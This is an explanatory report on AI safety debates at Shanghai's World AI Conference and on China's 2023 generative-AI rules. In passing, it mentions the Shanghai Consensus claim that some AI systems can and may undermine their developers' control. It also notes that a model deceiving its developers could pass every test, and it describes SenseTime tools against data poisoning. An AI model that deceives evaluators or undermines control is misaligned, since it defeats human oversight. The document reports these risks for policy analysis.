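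Developers of open models still make LeCun's argument. At WAIC 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu said that true security comes from openness rather than isolation, according to Yicai Global's *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (2026). China's leader, Xi Jinping, also backed open source in his speech there. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China still expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish. If that happens, developers will still release open models, but the state will decide which ones, an arrangement LeCun argued against in 2023.

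### Zhang Bo and the school song

Zhang Bo's complaint came from his own use of ChatGPT. About a year before the conference, when it was still a laboratory system, he asked it for the lyrics of Tsinghua's school song, and it confidently made some up. Zhang typed in the correct lyrics, but it still made them up when he asked again several times.

A language model produces likely text, and when a song seldom appears in its training data, the likely words can easily be wrong. Typing a correction doesn't change the model's parameters, so Zhang had run into the lack of memory that Yang Zhilin asked about.

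Zhang listed three weaknesses: errors are inevitable, a change in the prompt can produce a completely different answer, and the model can't detect its own errors and is hard to correct. These weaknesses are worse in combination. A bank can tolerate a known error rate if the system flags doubtful answers for a person to check, but not if it presents every answer with equal confidence. Testing also helps less when rewording a question may change the result.

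Zhang thought that ChatGPT showed "sparks" of AGI because it conversed much as people do and could handle many tasks in any field, whereas earlier AI had handled one task in one field. He thought it fell short of AGI because it had done this only for language. He credited three inventions: representing the meaning of words as numbers, the attention mechanism, and training by predicting the next word. Nobody, including the developers, could explain where the resulting abilities came from. Zhang considered understanding how the models work inside the "golden key" to further progress. He wanted a safe and controllable "third generation" of AI whose answers had to be correct.

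AI systems can be tested now, whereas a theory of large models may be decades away. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. At WAIC 2024, Wen Hui Bao reported, the American AI researcher and entrepreneur Gary Marcus called for independent bodies to test and audit AI systems before mass release, as regulators do with aircraft. But tests are a less reliable guide to a chatbot's behaviour than trials are to a drug's effects, because a chatbot can respond differently when a question is worded differently.

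Researchers have since made some progress of both kinds. At WAIC 2024, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, described ways to steer a model by adjusting the activity inside its network, according to Concordia AI (2024). This is close to what Zhang wanted, though Song also stressed how easily existing safety methods break under deliberate attack. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a project to mathematically verify the code that AI agents write. Verification can make an answer reliable even if nobody understands the model that produced it. But it only works where people can state exactly what a correct answer is, so it would not have helped with the song.

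### Present errors or future superintelligence

Musk was worried about AI that did not exist, and Zhang about AI that he was already using. Marcus argued at WAIC 2024 that the first worry displaces the second, because Silicon Valley keeps telling people that AGI will arrive by 2030 or even 2027, and anyone who believes it stops caring about the faults AI has now. He also suggested that large models had reached diminishing returns. The models of the next two years proved that wrong, which makes it harder to dismiss the talk of AGI as hype.

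The two worries have also moved closer together. In July 2025 leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus" at a meeting just before WAIC. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that their earlier statements had mostly placed the danger in the future, while in this one they said that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' control. That supports Musk's view of where AI is heading, but it doesn't show that anyone has built the superintelligence he described.

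It also makes Zhang Bo's argument more important than it might seem from the school song. A model that deceives its developers may behave well in every test, so the only reliable evidence would be inside the model. Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University said at WAIC 2024 that developers of AI agents needed to detect harmful behaviour from within the model. Someone who shares Musk's fear therefore has good reason to fund Zhang Bo's research.

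Researchers still disagree about how far AI safety needs its own research. LeCun said in 2023 that making AI more intelligent is also a way to make it more controllable, according to Wen Hui Bao. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, took nearly the opposite view at WAIC 2025. He said the techniques for training an AI that doesn't want to take control may be "moderately independent" of those that make it smarter, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). If Hinton is right, making models smarter won't by itself make them safe, but rival countries could share safety methods without giving away their lead.

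### No frontier safety forum in 2023

Frontier AI safety deals with severe risks from the most capable models, such as loss of human control. It almost certainly had no forum of its own at WAIC 2023. The Shanghai Municipal Government's outline of the programme lists ten main topics, including "rule of law and security", and includes plans for forums on governance, ethics and trustworthy AI, but none on frontier risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, doesn't mention one either in *AI Safety in China #1*, its review of that summer. A small session under another name remains possible, since the conference had so many forums.

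The roboticist Jianwei Zhang gave a plenary talk on the prospects of AGI and the challenges of safety and ethics (Crossmodal Learning, *Prof. Dr. Jianwei Zhang at World AI Conference*, 2023). Yicai Global (2023) lists a discussion of AI safety between Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, and Saifur Rahman, the president of the engineers' association IEEE. Tongji University published guidelines on the ethics of large models.

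Discussions of risk were more often about something other than the dangers of advanced AI. A forum on 7 July had the opportunities and risks of AGI in its title, but Wen Hui Bao reported that the main speaker, Dai Qionghai of Tsinghua, talked about computing power and electricity. Dai called computing power the biggest bottleneck in AI and favoured chips that calculate with light. At the science plenary the day before, according to Wen Hui Bao, the Turing Award winner David Patterson discussed the carbon emissions from training a model, which ranged from 0.012 to 284 tonnes. On the same stage, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua reassured a film director that the creative ideas would still come from people.

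Chinese scientists and executives were already discussing loss of control over AI, but mostly at other events, so WAIC 2023 was a poor guide to its own speakers' worries. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, warned of loss of control at a Beijing forum in May 2023. On 10 June, Concordia AI co-hosted a full day on AI safety and alignment there, where Andrew Yao and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell discussed how to achieve international cooperation before an AGI arms race began. At WAIC four weeks later, Yao talked about robots that learn new skills. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) reports that Yao and Zhang Yaqin were among the organisers of an October meeting on extreme risks, including human extinction.

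Concordia AI ran a forum on frontier AI safety in Hong Kong on 9 December 2023, where Zhang Bo gave the opening remarks. It brought the subject to WAIC on 5 July 2024.

### Frontier risk at later conferences

Several people at the 2024 forum had spoken about other topics a year before. Zhang Yaqin now listed loss of control and existential risk from AGI among his concerns, and proposed spending 10% of AI research effort on safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, introduced a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve at the same rate as capability. A Wen Hui Bao reporter heard at the conference that less than 1% of computing power went to safety. The article gives no source for the figure, but if it is even roughly right, actual practice was far from what either proposal called for.

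Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 conference, the first leader of that rank to attend, and returned in 2025. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, but the topic became more prominent. In 2025 one of the main sessions was explicitly about safety for the first time. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research institute for the telecommunications industry, warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said in the main forum that AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans can't predict or control.

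The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. An accompanying report tested 18 leading models against them. Five more companies signed voluntary safety commitments, joining 17 that had already done so. Concordia AI found the companies' accounts of how they were carrying out the commitments too generic to show what any one company did.

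In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote himself. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in DigiChina's collection that the speech contained his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that Chinese leaders use the term exactly as foreign safety researchers do, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group explains the timing by saying that officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but can't now that the models are near the frontier. Lu adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

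## How to govern generative AI: the forums and China's July 2023 rules

The CAC approved China's rules for generative AI on 23 May 2023, six weeks before the conference opened, and published them on 13 July, five days after it closed. The rules had therefore already been approved when Musk called for regulatory oversight on 6 July. At WAIC, universities, companies and state institutes released ethical guidelines, white papers and plans for testing models, none of which were binding. Under the CAC's rules, the authorities could suspend the service of a company that failed to comply.

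### What the forums produced

| Output | Who produced it | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing centre for large models | Unveiled at the opening ceremony | 6 July | Technical testing |
| Start of work on a national standard for testing large models | A Shanghai AI centre and six companies | 7 July | Technical testing |
| Ethical guidelines and risk assessment for large models | Tongji University | By 7 July | Voluntary guidance |
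| Draft convention on the ethics of generative AI | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | 7 July | Voluntary guidance |
| White paper on trusted AI | CAICT, Tsinghua University and Ant Group | 7 July | Research and recommendations |
| Large-model community | CAICT and more than a dozen companies | During WAIC | Industry cooperation |

Tongji University presented its guidelines at a forum in Yangpu district on the "intelligent society". According to Shine's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023), they addressed the risks of models like ChatGPT. The closing report by 杨 and 白 gives what are probably the Chinese titles: an operating guide to ethical norms for large models, and version 1.0 of a framework for assessing the risks of AI-generated content. An operating guide should be more useful to a developer than a list of principles,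 but neither report names a company that agreed to follow it. Tongji and Baidu also published a white paper on legal responsibility for fully self-driving cars.

Two officials of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, also spoke. Gabriela Ramos told the Tongji forum by video that AI can reproduce the discrimination in its data and further marginalize women and under-represented groups. She recommended UNESCO's principles on AI ethics, which are not binding. Shine says 103 member states had adopted them, but the correct number was 193.

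Shahbaz Khan, the head of UNESCO's East Asia office, said on 7 July that the world stood "at the precipice of a new era" and that the ethical challenges of AI needed immediate attention. China Daily's *Ethical governance of AI urged at WAIC* (2023) reports no specific proposal from him. It also wrongly names LeCun as a supporter of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He had publicly refused to sign the letter.

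Wang Liming, a law professor at Renmin University, thought the biggest legal problem with generative AI was infringement, because it is hard to determine who has infringed a right and who should pay. Wang considered existing law adequate for the moment, but wanted compliance standards soon and perhaps special legislation.

The large-model community of CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, included Alibaba, Baidu, JD and Cloudwalk. It planned to create an open platform for using models, hold exchanges with universities and work on governance risks, according to Shine's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions* (2023). CAICT's ethics convention was still a draft for comment, and CAICT hoped companies and research institutes would join it.

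The *2023 Trusted AI White Paper* covered resistance to attack, explainability, fairness and privacy, then the particular risks of large models and the tools for assessing them. Ant, one of its three publishers, was also showing new functions of its detection platform at WAIC, so it had a commercial interest in more assessment.

Testing could have done more than another ethics document to settle the disputes at the conference. Baidu, for example, had said its new model was 50% better than the old one without naming a test. A common standard would have made such claims comparable. The testing centre was a first step, but neither Shanghai Information Office's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023) nor Huanqiu explains what the centre would test or whether developers had to take part.

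Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, 360, Huawei Cloud and China Mobile led work on the national standard under a Shanghai AI innovation centre (Wang, 2023, *Large scale model testing standard set for China*). They knew the technology well, but those with their own models also had a reason to prefer tests on which those models did well.

On 18 July, ten days after WAIC closed, SenseTime (2023) announced SenseTrust, a set of tools for checking training data, models and finished applications. One tool looks for "poisoned" data, which someone has altered to plant a hidden weakness in a model. An "AI firewall" filters out inputs designed to fool a model, and another tool adds to generated content a digital watermark that only a decoder with the right key can read.

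SenseTime reported detection rates of over 95% for poisoned data and up to 98% for the firewall, but no false alarm rate. A filter that blocked everything would detect 100% of attacks, so detection rates alone are weak evidence that the tools work well.

### What the Interim Measures require

Seven agencies issued the Interim Measures: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministries of education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The Measures are departmental rules, which are binding but rank below laws passed by the legislature.

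The rules apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that uses generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or similar content. Companies that let others build on their models through a programming interface also count as providers. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China can have it blocked. Under Article 2 of the official Chinese text, organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

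The main duties, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives in English, follow a service from training to use:

- **Training data.** Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take effective steps to improve the data's quality. If people label the data by hand, the provider must write clear rules, train the workers and check samples of their work.
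- **Content.** Services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that the law prohibits, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Providers must also take steps against discrimination.
- **Labelling.** Providers must label generated images and video under the existing rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for media made or altered by algorithms.
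- **Users.** Providers must sign a service agreement with registered users, protect what they type, avoid collecting unnecessary personal information and handle complaints. They must also guard against minors becoming dependent on the service.

Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, in which the provider registers its algorithm with the regulator. Both requirements apply only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase, which leaves the authorities wide discretion.

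The Measures do little to solve Wang Liming's problem. They forbid providers from infringing intellectual property but don't specify whether training a model on a copyrighted book without permission counts as infringement.

### One chatbot, two uses

A bank that builds a chatbot on a model rented from a developer becomes a provider under the rules if it puts the chatbot on its website for anyone to use. It must then check that the base model and any training data it adds are lawful, sign agreements with registered users, publish a complaints procedure and protect customers' conversations.

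If a customer gets the chatbot to produce illegal text, the bank must promptly stop the output, remove the text, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If the customer was using the chatbot to break the law, the bank must also keep the records and act against the customer, for instance by suspending the account.

The bank almost certainly needs a security assessment if its chatbot will discuss any subject, including the news, but it might not need one if the chatbot only quotes mortgage rates.

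If only the bank's employees use the same chatbot, to summarise loan files, the Measures don't apply. Concordia AI wrote that the Measures "possibly" exempted internal business use, while *平衡与发展*, by 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, treats the exemption as certain. The Chinese wording supports the lawyers' reading, because it exempts organisations that "apply" (应用) the technology as well as those that research it.

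Data protection and cybersecurity law still apply to a company's internal chatbot, and the company also risks leaking confidential data through it. Zhou Kezhang, who chairs a large construction company, told WAIC that such a leak through AI could be fatal to a company.

The exemption ends when the bank opens the chatbot to customers. By then it may be too late to fix the training data, because a developer can't easily remove one document's influence from a finished model. A company that hopes to launch publicly therefore has good reason to follow the data rules from the start.

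### From the April draft to the final text

The CAC had published a draft on 11 April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) later marked up the changes clause by clause. Most of the changes favoured developers.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
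| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public, with an exemption for research and internal use (Art. 2) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective steps to make it more so (Art. 7) |
| Accuracy of outputs | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
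| User identity | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | Providers must sign an agreement with registered users (Art. 9) |
| Bad outputs | Providers must filter them and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Providers must promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch (Art. 6) | Only for services that could affect public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
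| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty (Art. 20) | No separate fine, but authorities can suspend the service (Art. 21) |

The accuracy clauses in the April draft mattered most because no developer could have complied with them. ChatGPT kept inventing words for Tsinghua's school song even after Zhang Bo repeatedly corrected it, and under the draft a public chatbot would have broken the rules each time it did this. Nor could a developer realistically have promised that all 1.6 trillion tokens of training text were true. The final text requires developers to make an effort, which they can demonstrate to inspectors.

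Some other changes were smaller than they look. In English translation, the draft seems to regulate all research, but the Chinese sentence can also mean research and development intended to serve the public. The final text removed this ambiguity. The draft's requirement that users give their real identities was based on the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force, so deleting the requirement did not necessarily make anonymous use legal.

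The final clause on bad outputs dropped the three-month deadline for developers and applied only to illegal content, rather than to every breach of the Measures, which in the draft had included inaccuracy. But it added a duty to report illegal content and lawbreaking users to the authorities.

Users also lost some protection in the final text, which dropped the draft's ban on providers building profiles of users from what they typed. It also limited the duty to prevent over-reliance to minors, where the draft had covered all users.

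### Room for developers, control of content

段, 蔡 and 金 concluded that the final text was more tolerant of an immature technology and put more weight on innovation. Cai Peng of another law firm, Zhong Lun, compared the two texts and likewise found the duties in the final one more restrained (2023). Both firms advise companies, but the text supports their reading. New articles encourage work on algorithms and chips, the sharing of computing power and the opening of public data. The NDRC and the science ministry, which promote technology, also signed the Measures, though they had not signed China's two previous sets of AI rules. Tencent's Wu Yunsheng had told WAIC that security and compliance were among the obstacles to building industry models, so developers stood to benefit from lighter duties.

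The final Measures did not loosen control of political content in the same way. Their list of prohibited content adds items that were not in the draft, such as endangering national security and harming the nation's image. But it drops a vague ban on anything that might disturb the economic or social order, and it ties the prohibitions to existing law. In an academic article on the Measures, Zou and Zhang find that the rules focus particularly on the safety and security of information content.

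A language model doesn't check its output against a rule, so it can produce a forbidden sentence as easily as a factual error. The CAC made allowances for factual errors but kept its absolute ban on prohibited political content. In practice, developers have to add filters, refuse whole subjects or risk punishment. The changes gave them a lot of freedom in how they built and tested models, but little in what a public chatbot could say about politics.

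The Measures also leave out the dangers that worried Musk. Concordia AI noted that they don't address loss of control over advanced AI, but thought the algorithm registry and security assessments might help manage such risks later. But at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, that same July, China's ambassador Zhang Jun said that people must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments.

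### Did the conference influence the rules?

The dates make it unlikely that the forums shaped the Measures. Comments on the draft closed on 10 May, according to Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023). According to the official text, a CAC executive meeting approved the Measures on 23 May, and the heads of the seven agencies issued them on 10 July, to take effect on 15 August.

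The other six agencies had to agree to the text, but the official version doesn't give the dates when they did. They could have asked for changes between 23 May and 10 July, so the published version may differ from the one the CAC approved. But WAIC closed on a Saturday and the Measures are dated the following Monday, so a speech at Friday's forums could have changed them only if seven agencies had agreed on new wording over the weekend. Accounts of the conference contain no evidence that they did.

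The public consultation explains the changes much better. 段, 蔡 and 金 write that the final text drew widely on the comments, and the companies that exhibited at WAIC had a month to submit theirs. The CAC and three of the other issuing agencies also sponsored the conference, so any similarity between the forums and the Measures may come from officials who worked on both.

It is more plausible that the draft rules influenced the forums. The draft had been public for almost three months when the forums opened, and anyone writing guidelines for large models in China would have read it. Concordia AI notes that the CAC took only three months to go from draft to final text, compared with nine for its rules on deep synthesis. WAIC took place near the end of those three months and was a good occasion for companies to show that they took governance seriously.

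### From the first approvals to plans for an AI law

The first large group of chatbots opened to the general public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Measures took effect. The approved companies included Baidu, SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax. Until then, Baidu had restricted access to Ernie Bot.

"Approval" is a stronger word than the Measures use. Article 17 requires an assessment and a filing but, unlike the draft, doesn't explicitly require them before launch. The companies waited anyway, which suggests the system worked more like licensing than the wording implies.

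The filing requirement did not keep many models off the market, at least in Shanghai. The city's Science and Technology Commission counted 137 large models that had completed filing by the end of 2025, up from 60 a year earlier. These totals don't show how many developers failed, gave up or trained their models to avoid difficult subjects.

Meanwhile, Shanghai was encouraging developers to build more large models. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), issued on 20 October 2023, promised them rewards for major results. The city's internet regulator was one of the five bodies that issued it, so it was helping to promote the models it policed.

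A broader AI law has taken longer. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in June 2023. On 15 August, the day the Interim Measures took effect, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law. It proposed a national AI office, permits for a list of high-risk uses, and yearly outside reports on the developers of base models. To get a permit, a developer would need technical measures to keep the system under control and staff who understood human supervision of AI. The proposal had no official force, but it covered loss of control, which the Measures had left out.

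The government instead added to its rules piece by piece. Since 1 September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden marks in the file data. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes an article on AI that provides for research support and stronger risk monitoring.

Voluntary guidance continued alongside the law. At WAIC in July 2025, CAICT led the release of a safety commitments framework that covered frontier risks, as 汪 (2025) reports in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*. CAICT's draft convention two years earlier had dealt with the ethics of generative AI.
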